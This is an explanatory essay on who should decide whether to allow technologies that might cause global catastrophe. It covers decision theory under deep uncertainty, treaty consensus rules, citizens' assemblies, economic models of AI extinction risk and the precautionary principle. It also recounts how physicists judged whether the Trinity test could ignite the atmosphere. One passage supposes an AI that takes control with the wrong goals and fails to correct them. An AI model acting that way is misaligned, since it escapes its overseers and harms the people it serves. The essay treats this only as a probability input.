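# Who should decide whether to permit a technology that might cause a global catastrophe

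## What has to be decided, and who could decide it

Some technologies could greatly improve human life but could also cause a global catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of civilisation or the human species that reaches far outside the country that took the risk. A permission decision is a decision to allow, delay or forbid the development or use of such a technology. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Seth Baum, 2014) describes the choice as one between using the technology at the risk of catastrophe and forgoing its benefits. It compares this to deciding whether to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people who live comfortably would decline, but someone poor and ill, whom the money might cure, has less to lose and more to gain, and might reasonably play. The right decision therefore depends partly on how humanity would fare without the technology.

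Refusing a technology can also carry a catastrophic risk. Baum illustrates this with invented figures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason across as many fields as a human. Suppose AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out from other causes without it. If a successful AGI removed those other dangers, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving if it built AGI and a 40% chance if it didn't.

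### Known risk and deep uncertainty

An engineer who has tested ten thousand valves can give a failure rate that other engineers will accept, even if they disagree about whether it is low enough. Under deep uncertainty, no probability for the outcome is reliable enough for informed people to agree on. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses a wider definition, which also covers disagreement about how the system works and how to value the possible outcomes. So two governments could accept the same forecast and still be unable to agree on a decision, because one cares more about present poverty and the other about distant generations.

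Anyone can state a probability as a degree of belief. As Heal and Millner (2017) recount, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by a subjective probability. The method applies even to a question such as whether life exists elsewhere in the universe. Heal and Millner add that later work in decision theory has challenged its use under deep uncertainty. Two people in a group can also both obey the axioms while their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differ a thousandfold, and Savage's result gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Choosing who decides then partly means choosing whose estimate counts.

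The decision is harder when the benefit is unknown as well as the harm. If a new solvent might poison the oceans and would at best make paint slightly cheaper, a government can refuse it without knowing the odds of poisoning, because it knows roughly how little it would give up. If the benefit is unknown, the government can't tell how much it would give up by refusing. In another of Baum's examples, an AGI would either kill everyone or double the human population with no loss in quality of life. At a 50% risk, the expected population is the same with or without it. If success would multiply the population by ten, the break-even risk rises to 90%; if by a thousand, to 99.9%. (For a multiple of *k* it is 1 − 1/*k*.) Few people would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction on that reasoning, and Baum offered the calculations as questions, not as a rule. Still, anyone who weighs risk against benefit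 needs some idea of the benefit before calling a risk too high, even when the risk is known exactly. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require restraint before anyone has proved harm, appeals to people partly because it seems to offer a way to decide without estimating the benefit.

Decision-makers can go wrong in two ways. They can allow a technology they should have refused (wrongful permission), or forbid or delay one they should have allowed (wrongful refusal). Stratospheric geoengineering, which would inject particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet, illustrates both.

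The particles stay up for only about five or ten years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would quickly rise again while people were already struggling with that disaster. If civilisation could have endured ordinary warming but not that sudden jump, allowing the injections would have been a wrongful permission. Suppose instead that governments banned injections that would have run safely, and warming then made heat and humidity lethal outdoors across much of the world's land. The ban would have been a wrongful refusal.

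Nobody yet knows which supposition is closer to the truth. Baum worried that the injections might have to continue for centuries. He cited estimates that put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year, which he thought made such a war virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. But at the lower estimate, war is far from certain over three centuries. The chance over that period is about 26%, compared with about 95% at the higher estimate. Baum concluded that there was no good answer on geoengineering yet.

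Outcomes also don't reliably reveal the errors. A man who plays Russian roulette for a trivial prize has chosen badly even if he survives. Wrongful refusals are even harder to spot, because nobody can identify the people a forbidden technology would have saved.

### The possible deciders

The candidates differ in whom they represent, in who can stop a decision and in what makes it stick.

| Decider | Who is represented | Who can block permission | What enforces the decision |
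|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (a company, laboratory or state programme) | Owners, funders and staff | Its managers and funders | Control over its own work only |
| Expert body | The relevant professions | Enough of its members, under its own rules | The powers of whoever appointed it; otherwise reputation |
| National legislature or regulator | Citizens of one country, through elections | A majority of legislators; often a second chamber, a president or a court | Licences, fines and criminal law within its borders |
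| Popular vote | Voters of one city or country | A majority of those who vote, unless the law sets another threshold | The law of that city or country |
| Treaty body, consensus rule | Governments of member states | Any single member | Members' own laws and inspections |
| Treaty body, supermajority rule | Governments of member states | A minority large enough to deny the required share | The same, though outvoted members may leave or ignore the result |
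| Global citizens' assembly | The world's population, through a random sample | Enough of its members, under its own rules | Nothing, unless governments adopt its recommendations |

The table assumes that someone has proposed permitting the technology and needs the decider's approval. Often no approval is needed, because a developer in a country without a relevant law can go ahead anyway. Where many developers can do this, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A national law prevents this in only one country, and it gives no say to people abroad, whom a global catastrophe would also harm.

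Treaty bodies give more countries a say, but their delegates represent governments, some of which never face a free election. Many of these bodies use a consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no party formally objects. One is the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which manages fishing and conservation in the Southern Ocean. Goldsworthy (2022), in *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR*, followed members' proposals from 1982 to 2019 and found that the commission adopted most of them, usually in amended form and within two meetings. She also found that it had no working way to proceed when one or two members could not accept a text. The consensus rule also applies to enforcement. When other members sought to sanction a Russian vessel, the *Palmer*, for illegal fishing, Russia vetoed the sanction.

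A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, demographically balanced group that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. National assemblies usually get their question from a government or parliament, which then decides what to do with the answer. No equivalent authority exists for the world. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) describes how the first global assembly, in 2021, started without one. The organisers used population density data to draw a hundred points around the globe. Local organisations then approached people at random on doorsteps and in the street, and the organisers chose a hundred of them to match the world by age, gender, education and views on climate change. Members deliberated online for 68 hours, with live interpretation into their own languages. Mellier and Wilson, who helped to organise the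 assembly, judged that its effect on institutions was probably limited.

A 2026 assembly on food and climate brought together 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories. According to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), written by an organiser, they agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85% support. Governments are free to ignore all of them. These exercises show that a small, very mixed group can reach broad agreement on recommendations. They are weaker evidence of how such a group would behave if its vote could stop a technology, because neither had that power. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI now wants to make global citizen deliberation part of the international governance of artificial intelligence.

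### What happens when nobody agrees

Every procedure has a default, which is what happens if it reaches no decision. If a technology needs agreement before anyone may use it, deadlock means refusal, but if a ban needs agreement, deadlock means permission. The effect of letting any member block a decision therefore depends on whether members are being asked to approve the technology or a ban on it.

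A consensus rule can act as a precaution, by blocking the expansion of a risky activity, or as a permission, by blocking limits on it. It did both at the October 2025 meeting of the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR). Norway proposed raising the annual limit on the krill catch from 620,000 tonnes to nearly 1.2 million, and other members proposed new marine reserves. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reported that Russia and China vetoed the reserves. Neither proposal passed, so the old catch limit stayed in place and the waters that members wanted to close stayed open. Krill fishing doesn't threaten civilisation, but a consensus rule would work the same way for a technology that might.

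Australia's statement to the meeting, in CCAMLR's official report, shows how naturally people see only one side of a consensus rule. Its delegation complained that consensus was "about moving together, not a right of veto". It then welcomed the survival of the krill limit, but the limit had survived because Australia and others would not agree to raise it without further safeguards.

When a restriction expires, the default changes from forbidding an activity to allowing it. Until 2024 a separate CCAMLR measure spread the krill catch across several areas. Renewing it required consensus, so it lapsed when one member declined. In the next season the fleet reached the overall limit for the first time and took more than half of the catch from a single area. The commission's Scientific Committee advised that the limit alone was not precautionary and that members urgently needed to spread the catch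 again. Most members agreed, but China answered that fishing is naturally concentrated and that the concentration had done no ecological harm. The advice was not binding and led to no new measure. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that a year later the commission again ended its meeting with no new reserves and no new krill rules. A moratorium, a ban meant to last until a date or until some stated condition is met, has the same problem if decisions require consensus. One objector can end it if it needs renewal, or keep it going indefinitely if members must agree to lift it.

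Members who want a restriction can sometimes act without the treaty body. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that a Russian veto kept several items off the group's control list, and that a growing number of states and the European Union then imposed their own controls on those items. This weakened the default of permitting exports, but only for exports from the places that imposed controls.

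### The price of a high threshold

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) analyze how many people should have to agree to a decision. They imagine one person choosing a voting rule before she knows which issues will come up, and weighing two kinds of costs. External costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose on her. They fall as the required number rises, and reach zero under unanimity, since she can then veto anything that would hurt her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the required number. If *n* of the group's *N* members must agree, she should choose the *n* that minimizes *C(n)* + *D(n)*, where *C* is external costs and *D* is decision-making costs.

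The second cost rises steeply as the number of members who must agree approaches unanimity. When a proposal needs only some of the members, the others can replace a member who demands too much. When it needs all of them, each has a monopoly on a consent the others need, and can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock included the value of bargains that never happen in these costs, and thought the total might approach infinity in a large group. In the next chapter of their book, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they concluded that a rational person would always want unanimity if the costs of reaching decisions were negligible.

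A toy calculation shows how higher stakes raise the best threshold for agreement. If *s* is the share of members who must agree, external costs are 100(1 − *s*), and decision-making costs are 10/(1 − *s*), then the total is lowest when *s* is about 68%. If the external costs are ten times larger, the best threshold rises to 90%. The formulas are invented, but the direction matches Buchanan and Tullock's view that people will want something close to unanimity where a collective decision could damage them severely. They found nothing special about a simple majority.

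For a permission decision, the default determines which losses count under each of the two costs. If a treaty body must approve a technology before anyone uses it, a high threshold protects members against wrongful permission, and the benefits lost through wrongful refusal count as costs of failing to agree. If the body must instead approve a ban, a high threshold protects developers and their governments from an unwanted restriction, and the catastrophe that a ban might have prevented counts as a cost of failing to agree. Buchanan and Tullock allowed for this, noting that failure to restrict private activity "may also be quite costly". A person might even prefer no collective procedure to one whose threshold was so low that she feared being outvoted, or so high that the group never decided anything.

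Two of Buchanan and Tullock's assumptions fit badly here. The first is that someone can estimate the external-cost curve. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can do so with any confidence, so the theory gives the shape of the trade-off but no number. The second is that people choose the rule without knowing which side they will be on. The few countries able to build an advanced technology usually know who they are, and Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their account has little relevance where one predictable coalition already holds a clear advantage.

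### Two grounds for accepting a decision

People on the losing side of a decision may accept it as legitimate because of who took part in it or because the procedure produces good results. Political scientists often call these input and output legitimacy. People can take part by voting, by being represented by a government, or by having a fair chance of being selected in a lottery. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

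CCAMLR draws legitimacy from both its consensus procedure and its results. Goldsworthy notes that people tend to see consensus as democratic and therefore legitimate, and that it commits members to what they have agreed. She also judges the commission by its record. It has cut illegal fishing and seabird deaths on fishing lines, and some badly depleted fish stocks have recovered enough to allow controlled fishing again. It has done worse at creating reserves and responding to climate change. People can therefore disagree about how well the commission has performed while agreeing that every member had a voice.

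An expert committee can have an excellent record even if the people who bear the risk have almost no part in its decisions. For ordinary regulation that record may be enough, because the committee decides many similar cases and the public can see how they turn out. There is no such series of cases for a technology that might end civilisation. If permitting it goes wrong, there may be nobody left to revise the procedure, and if it is forbidden, nobody can observe the benefits that were lost. Anyone who defends the decision by its results therefore has to argue from how the same people handled smaller risks, or from how well they reasoned before the outcome was known.

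## How much risk an uncertain benefit can justify

### The break-even risk

Suppose a technology brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *C* if it causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*. Permitting it has a better expected outcome than refusing it if (1 − *p*)*B* exceeds *pC*, so the break-even risk is *B*/(*B* + *C*). For a benefit of 20 and a loss of 100, the break-even risk is 20/120, or about 17%. Baum's 1 − 1/*k* comes from the same formula, with the present population as the loss and the additional people as the benefit.

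Now suppose informed people agree that a catastrophe would cost 100, but their estimates of *p* run from 0.1% to 10% and their estimates of *B* from 1 to 100. The break-even risk could be anything from 1% to 50%. The most optimistic person expects a gain of 99.9 against a loss of 0.1, and the most pessimistic expects a gain of 0.9 against a loss of 10. Someone in the middle, who puts the risk at 1% and the benefit at 10, would permit the technology because she expects a gain of 9.9 against a loss of 1. But she would have to refuse it if the risk were ten times higher or the benefit a tenth as large, and neither error would be surprising.

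Agreeing on one of the numbers may not be enough to settle the decision. If everyone agreed that the risk was 10%, permitting the technology would make sense only if the benefit were above about 11, which is near the middle of the range they still disagree about.

### The value of waiting

The break-even formula compares permission with refusal, but a government can often postpone the choice. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and yielding a benefit of 20, and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. Permitting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Now suppose a test could show conclusively whether the technology is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 18. The government would permit the technology only if it passed, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. Although the 10% risk is well below the break-even of 17%, immediate permission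 is worth only about half as much as waiting.

Waiting here raises expected value by 8.2, because it avoids an expected loss of 10 and gives up 1.8 of expected benefit. Delay stays worthwhile unless it cuts the benefit below about 8.9, less than half of the original. Waiting can be worthwhile even with an imperfect test. If the test caught only half of dangerous technologies and never failed a safe one, waiting would have an expected value of 11.2, compared with 8 for permitting the technology now.

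Waiting helps only if it can reveal a danger. If the government waited, learned nothing and then gave permission anyway, the result would be worth 6.2, less than if it had given permission at once. Waiting also matters less when a mistake is reversible. A government that could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble, and recover most of the 100, would have little reason to wait.

### Learning while a technology spreads

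A government can also permit a technology in some uses before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may be prone to a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

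If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a planner who wants the highest expected output should let a sector adopt it when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [ *O*/(*r* − *h*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*) ].

The left side is this year's gain, the sector's output with the new technology (*N*) minus its output with the old (*O*). The right side is the expected loss, the product of the belief that the new technology is disaster-prone (*μ*), the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive (*λ*), the chance that the sector gets stuck (*η*), and what a stuck sector loses permanently. The permanent loss, in square brackets, is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Damage as a multiple of that output is *d*, the discount rate is *r*, and the growth rates of the new and old technologies are *g* and *h*.

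The belief *μ* falls as time passes without a disaster. If it starts at *m*, then after *t* quiet years Bayes's rule gives

*μ* = *m*e^(−*λt*) / (*m*e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *m*).

If the planner starts with a 10% belief that the technology is disaster-prone, and the arrival rate of a disaster would then be 0.1 a year, ten years without one lower that belief to about 3.9%. A disaster-prone technology would have had a 63% chance of producing a disaster by then, so the absence of one is evidence of safety. As the belief falls, the planner opens more sectors, starting with those where damage would be smallest.

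Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% initial probability that the new technology would lead to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. They also assumed a 50% chance that a sector using the technology could not switch back after a disaster, and damage of one to five times the sector's output. The old technology grew by 2% a year. In their model, full adoption took about 40 years when the new technology grew by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it grew by 3.8%.

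In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows along with its capabilities. The paper's figures illustrate this with a discount rate of 4%, when the new technology is 20% more productive than the old one and the believed probability of disaster has fallen to 5%. If the technology grows at 2.6%, the planner should allow adoption wherever damage would be below 2.3 times output, which is about a third of sectors. At 3.8% growth, the limit drops to 1.2 times output, and fewer than 5% of sectors qualify. This year's gain is the same in both cases, but the future damage in a sector stuck with the new technology, discounted to the present, is worth 71 times its first year's damage at the slower growth rate and 500 times at the faster one.

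The result depends on that link between damage and capability. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), the result reverses if the damage has a fixed size, and adoption should then be faster when growth is faster. They think damage grows in proportion to capability for many of the dangers people expect from AI, such as disinformation, which does more harm the better it is. That assumption fits extinction less well. A pandemic that kills everyone is equally bad however fast the technology behind it was improving. Better capabilities might make such a pandemic more likely, but the model doesn't allow for that.

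The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate however little it adopts the technology, and this assumption matters more for a permission decision. It means that the believed probability of disaster falls even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and argued that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Their argument is reasonable for disinformation, but if a machine has been switched off for ten years, the absence of a disaster in that time is little evidence of what will happen when someone switches it on.

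*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that harm shows up only through use. Its model has two periods. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 20 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, does damage of 100 in each. A government that could learn nothing would adopt it only if the probability of harm were below 20%. If a period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful and the government can then withdraw it, the government should adopt at any probability up to 33% (ignoring discounting), because it can use what it learns in the first period to decide whether to continue in the second.

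If adoption can't be undone, governments that can learn about a technology by using it should start with more moderate levels of adoption. With the same numbers, a government that puts the probability of harm at 15% should start with about 70% adoption instead of full adoption, and one that puts it at 21% should start with nearly half instead of none.

Gans was writing about harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, which a society can observe, survive and respond to. Learning through use doesn't help if the first evidence of harm is the catastrophe itself. It can still help with a dangerous technology if failures in small trials stay small enough for people to survive and learn from them. Whether they do depends on the particular technology, and we can't determine that from the economics.

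The best time for AI developers to pause also depends on what they would learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a takeoff, a period of rapid gains in AI capability. In its model, a one-month pause at the start cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12. If developers move their research computing into safety work during the pause, the reduction more than doubles, to 0.255. Later pauses help less, and after about month 16 they do net harm. By then, running the existing system is already dangerous, and few risky steps remain that new knowledge could make safer. This pattern could reverse if stronger models made safety research much more productive.

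### How much extinction risk prosperity can buy

Economists have also tried to calculate the break-even risk for a technology that could kill everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that would either kill everyone at once or raise consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. As an extreme case, it also considers a benefit of an immediate jump to infinite consumption.

In Jones's model, the acceptable risk depends on risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit, but at 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones set the value of a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption, based on the value American policymakers place on preventing a death. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that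 a planner in his model would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lifespans doubled | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% figure shows how a ceiling on wellbeing limits acceptable risk. With risk aversion of 2, life at today's American consumption scores 6 and life with infinite consumption scores 7. If consumption would otherwise stand still, a planner should therefore accept a risk of at most one seventh, about 14%, to gain infinite consumption. But once the planner discounts the future, ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

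The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, so doubling lifespans from 100 to 200 years raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when risk aversion is 2. Whether someone should accept a 25% chance of extinction can therefore depend on whether she expects the technology to make people richer or to cure their diseases.

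Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones discounted the future less, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction then meant a greater loss. When the benefits also included longer lives, discounting the future less raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many later generations would live longer too.

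Jones treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse than this implies, and they should set lower limits on acceptable risk than he did.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for extinction that comes long after an AI has taken control, for instance because the AI's side effects build up unnoticed. Years without a catastrophe are therefore weaker evidence of safety than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Growiec and Prettner found that a planner whose wellbeing has an upper limit would pay heavily to reduce the risk, and might forgo the technology if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. A planner without such a limit might accept the risk, but would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

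Two scenarios can have similar probabilities of extinction but very different chances of a large benefit. One set of illustrative scenarios combines the chances that transformative AI arrives, takes control, has the wrong goals from the start, and fails to correct its goals later. Setting all four at 50% gives a 19% chance of doom and a 6% chance of the best outcome, an AI-run economy that serves people well. Another scenario treats arrival as certain and bad goals as unlikely. Its chance of doom is similar, at 15%, but its chance of the best outcome is 65%.

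Besides permitting or refusing a technology, a government can spend money on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in lost activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even without counting future generations. How much that spending would reduce the risk is also uncertain.

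### A year of science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether the world would be better off if science paused for a year. His main worry was that advances in biology will let more people engineer deadly viruses. A pause would delay that danger by a year, but the world would also lose a year's progress in health and income. Clancy assumed that the danger would begin in about 15 years, but that a discovery takes about 74 years to benefit the average person, because useful technologies spread around the world much more slowly than viruses.

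Leaving extinction aside, he found that science does more good than harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.13% to 0.15% of the world's population in an average year. The upper figure equals one disaster every six and a half years that kills 1% of humanity.

For forecasts, he used a tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. The superforecasters' answers implied extra deaths of 0.0021% a year, and the biosecurity specialists' answers implied 0.0385%. Both figures are far below the break-even level, so the two groups could agree that science should continue despite their different estimates of the danger.

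That agreement disappears once extinction is possible. Clancy put the yearly risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.00016% using the superforecasters' answers and 0.023%, about 140 times higher, using the specialists'. On the specialists' figures, a pause is worthwhile if the future beyond the next great transformation of society is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figures, that future would have to be worth more than roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years of it. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for ten thousand years at about its present size would pause science if she believed the specialists and continue it if she believed the superforecasters.

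### Rules that need no probabilities

Some people respond to numbers like these by looking for a rule that doesn't use them, such as the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. But it doesn't require anyone to forbid anything, and a government still needs some estimate of costs and benefits to know which measures are cost-effective.

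The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precaution when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. This amounts to a ban on any technology that nobody can prove safe without using it.

Maximin, a more exact rule, requires a decision-maker to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If permission could end in extinction and refusal could at worst leave life as it is, maximin requires refusal. The rule would be absurd if applied everywhere, since it would forbid crossing a road to collect a fortune. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore defended it only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls. Decision-makers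 must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have realistic outcomes that the decision-makers could not accept.

The paint solvent that might poison the oceans meets all of these conditions. A technology with a vast possible benefit can fail the condition that people care little about further gains, because people who are very poor or ill care a great deal about doing better than they do now.

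Jones's table helps show when Gardiner's condition holds. If risk aversion is 2 or 3 and the technology offers only wealth, the condition is nearly true, because even infinite wealth would add little to a comfortable life. The condition fails if the technology would double lifespans. So a government must first judge how large the benefit might be and what kind it is, a judgement that maximin seemed to make unnecessary.

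Maximin also assumes that refusal is safe. In Baum's AGI example humanity could die out either way, so maximin can't choose between the options.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar, more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because every option carries risks, so they forbid every option. A country that rejects nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is proved safe may let patients die. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He still favoured special precautions against catastrophe where probabilities are unknown, provided that governments consider the costs and risks of those precautions.

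The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that the paralysis comes from leaving the principle vague. A usable version has to state what harm it covers, how much evidence of that harm it requires and what precaution should follow. Steel added that the version used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. If several precautions pass this test, decision-makers should prefer the least costly.

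A rule might forbid any action that has a scientifically plausible way of causing a global catastrophe. This would forbid the solvent but allow a ban on it, because nobody can describe how more expensive paint would cause such a catastrophe. The rule therefore avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, in which precaution forbids every option. The paralysis does arise for solar geoengineering, because both the injections and unchecked warming could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Steel's approach then allows a search for a version of the rule that forbids only one of them, perhaps by demanding stronger evidence, or for a milder precaution, such as a short delay for research.

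This answers the charge that precaution must contradict itself, but it shifts the dispute to how much evidence makes a route to catastrophe plausible. Whoever sets that standard can often get the answer she wanted if she may adjust it after seeing what each version recommends.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) starts from a premise close to Sunstein's, that regulation causes harm as well as reducing risk. It recommends rules that regulators review and update as they learn, and separate planning for extreme outcomes, which a review might come too late to prevent.

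### Whose estimates, risk aversion and losses count

A procedure for permission decisions must settle several things that these rules take as given, including whose estimates to use. The forecasters in Clancy's tournament spent dozens of hours on the task, exchanged arguments and could win prizes for accuracy, yet the extinction risks implied by their forecasts still differed by a factor of 140. Averaging the two figures doesn't avoid the choice, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average is about 0.012% a year, close to the specialists' view, while the geometric mean, which treats ratios evenly, is about 0.002%. Experts' estimates can also be wrong for reasons that averaging can't correct, as later cases show.

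People also differ in their attitudes to risk, partly because their circumstances differ. In a simpler version of Jones's model, people should keep using a dangerous AI as long as the yearly risk of extinction is below the growth rate it produces divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and risk aversion of 2, a person with average American consumption should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year. The limit rises to 4% for someone with half that consumption and falls to 0.8% for someone with twice as much. A world vote might therefore favour a gamble that rich countries would refuse, even if every voter believed the same forecast.

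But the public may have no say in the decision. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and judge from these leaders' careers and public statements that they are exceptionally willing to take existential risks. Competition may also push them to take such risks. Humanity would then act as if it were much less cautious than its average member.

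How much risk seems justified also depends on whose losses the decider counts. Acemoglu and Lensman consider firms that bear only part of the damage they might cause. In their example, a firm in a sector where the social damage would be four times output acts as if the damage would be only twice output. With the figures used earlier, the planner would open a third of sectors at 2.6% growth, but firms left to themselves would adopt the technology in every sector. Firms might also adopt it in the wrong order, if the uses that would harm society most are the ones that would harm their owners least.

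A tax equal to the damage each firm ignores would correct this, but only if the government setting it counted everyone's losses. When the damage falls abroad, a national government has the same incentive as the firm to ignore it. One way to give foreign losses weight is to require the consent of the people who would bear them. The size of the possible loss can then help determine how large a majority should be needed.

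## Physics experiments approved by experts: the Trinity test and the Large Hadron Collider

Before the first nuclear explosion, and again before two large particle colliders started up, physicists had to judge whether an experiment might destroy the world. Each time, a small group of experts decided that it wouldn't. The rest of humanity shared the risk but had no vote in the decision.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

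In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

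Such a fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as X-rays, which escape easily because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even so, in their calculations the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at roughly 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, with all the energy going into the air, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

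Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they allowed for a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted more work on the subject because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

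Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the Oak Ridge laboratory did not build an accelerator to measure this until the early 1950s, and that fusion proved less likely than assumed in LA-602. Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts in July. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress the difference.

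Waiting for better data would have created a political problem. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) points out that postponing the test would have left President Truman to begin the Potsdam conference without knowing whether he had a working bomb. Germany had already surrendered, so the original reason for the project, fear of a German bomb, no longer applied.

Few people outside the project knew of the question. Shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that there was no evidence the scientists had ever raised the matter with civilian leaders. In Germany, a version of the question did reach Hitler. Philip Ball recounts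 in *Nautilus* that armaments minister Albert Speer asked physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely, and got no clear answer. Hitler disliked the prospect, but that isn't why the German project stalled.

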